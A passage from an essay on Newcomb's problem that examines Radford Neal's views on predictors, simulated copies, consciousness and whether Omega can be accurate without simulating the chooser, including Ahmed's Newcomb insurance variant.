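But one-boxers in Toronto can't argue that they end up richer than two-boxers. Either everyone finds the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more. Neal thinks this makes it clear that you should take both boxes. He suspects that people feel otherwise because there are too many possible causes linking their choice to the majority's to picture. The climate might affect how Torontonians think, or many of them might have read the same book. In the smoking lesion problem, there are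 only two possibilities to imagine, having the lesion or not, and smoking is obviously better in both.

The one-boxer can raise the question again by looking at more than one city. Suppose Omega runs the game in 100 cities of the same size, and one-boxers make up 80% of the population in half of them and 20% in the rest. Across all the cities, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Neal considers a similar comparison for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people must each choose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. If people meet only members of their own group, and some groups cooperate more than others, cooperators can do better on average. He still recommends defecting, because you can't control which group you are in.

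That seems right about control and explains the gap, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a good sign is itself a reason to act. The impersonal problem is a stronger objection to the idea that the forecast is a copy of you, because Omega has formed no view about you in particular and may have filled the boxes without knowing you exist.

### What if Omega's computer is not conscious?

If forecasts don't count as copies, your choice may depend on whether a simulation is conscious, which is also awkward. Neal would one-box against a conscious simulation, but would treat the output of an unconscious one, which philosophers call a zombie, like a forecast from records. The reason is that you would know you were not the unconscious simulation. Neal states this view without arguing for it.

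Suppose two infallible Omegas run the same program on different hardware, and only the first machine is conscious. One-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, whichever Omega they face. On Neal's view, you should still take one box from the first Omega and both from the second.

A causal theorist can reply that consciousness matters here only as evidence of where you are. If you can't be the program, nothing you do now will fill the box, and it is no stranger for your choice to depend on that than on any other fact about your situation. A functionalist can add that the example is impossible, because two machines that work the same way can't differ in whether they are conscious.

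In practice, you would also have to be very sure that the machine was a zombie before you took both boxes. Let *z* be your probability that Omega's program is conscious and that you therefore might be it. The calculation is then the same as for an Omega that simulates you with probability *z*. With the usual prize of $1,000,000, a causal reasoner who uses thirding one-boxes if *z* is above 0.1%, and one who uses halfing does so if *z* is above about 0.2%. Few people could be that confident that a machine that reproduced their every thought had no experiences. With a prize of $3,000, however, the thresholds rise to 1/3 and 1/2, and reasonable people could choose differently because they disagree about consciousness.

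The difficulty remains even if functionalism is true, because Omega might take shortcuts. It could look up when your pencil will break instead of simulating the pencil, then store the results of your arithmetic instead of working through it, and keep replacing steps until no part of the process deliberated. If the forecast stayed accurate throughout, an FDT reasoner would one-box at every stage where the shortcuts still represented her decision function, but a causal reasoner would switch to two-boxing once it became too unlikely that the process contained a conscious copy of her.

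Neal recognises that some processes may be too accurate to count as prediction from categories but not detailed enough to be conscious. He says it is hard to tell whether such processes exist without a better understanding of consciousness. If they do, they give FDT its best case against him.

He also mentions a conscious but flawed simulation that can spot inconsistencies in its surroundings and work out that it is a simulation. The simulated participant should then take one box and the real one should take both, so Omega would not stay accurate for long.

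### Can Omega be accurate without simulating you?

Aaronson and Neal both claim that near-perfect prediction always requires a full simulation. If they are right, the middle ground matters less, because you would know from Omega's record alone that you might be simulated. Aaronson argues that people can base their choice on anything they like, so Omega has to be able to predict everything about them. Neal reaches a similar conclusion by asking how accurately statistics could predict a person's choice.

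Twenty yes-or-no questions sort people into more than a million categories, and Omega would need to observe hundreds of millions of people to get good figures for every category. It can avoid much of this work by assuming that the answers combine in simple ways. If only pairs of answers interact, 231 numbers are enough. But if Omega wants to use everything about your brain, down to the strength of individual synapses, nobody in its records will be much like you, and no simple pattern will cover the differences. Neal thinks that Omega would then have to use its knowledge of how brains work to follow your thoughts in detail.

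This is persuasive for people whose decision could go either way, but many people are easier to predict. Neal himself expects few participants in the standard problem to keep changing their minds. Someone who has defended one-boxing in print for thirty years will probably take one box, and Omega could predict that by reading their work. If Omega invited only people with settled views, it might predict very accurately without simulating anyone.

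A participant who knows her own views and realises that Omega has read her articles can work out what is in the box before she chooses. To be highly accurate and still leave you with a Newcomb problem, Omega would need to find a sign of your decision that you can't detect yourself and that remains reliable however long you think. This is logically possible. Neal's claim is a plausible guess about human brains, and it would be risky to conclude that you may be a simulation just because Omega has been right 100 times.

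The accuracy Omega can reach without a simulation also depends on the problem. In Newcomb insurance, a variant by Ahmed that Neal discusses, the opaque box contains $100 or nothing and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, you must bet on whether Omega predicted you correctly. If you bet that Omega was wrong, you win $75 if it was and lose $25 if it was right.

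Suppose you plan to bet that Omega was wrong. If you think it expected you to take one box, you do best to take two, for a total of $175. But once you lean towards two, you should suspect it expected two, and then taking one box is better because you gain $75 instead of losing $25. A causal reasoner who plans both steps together can go back and forth like this until time runs out. The final choice may depend on an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. Neal concludes that even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of such a person.

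A simulation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a world that obeyed classical physics, Omega could in principle measure every molecule in your body without disturbing you, and calculate what you would do. Quantum physics forbids this, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. This limit wouldn't matter if thinking involved only the coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that Omega could create a conscious being very similar to you, but that for some people this being would quite often make a different choice.

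These obstacles disappear if the participant is an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer. Omega could predict the AI's choice perfectly by copying its state exactly and running the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings. Neal regards this as a different problem from the standard one, which concerns human beings, and he leaves open whether the right decision would be the same.
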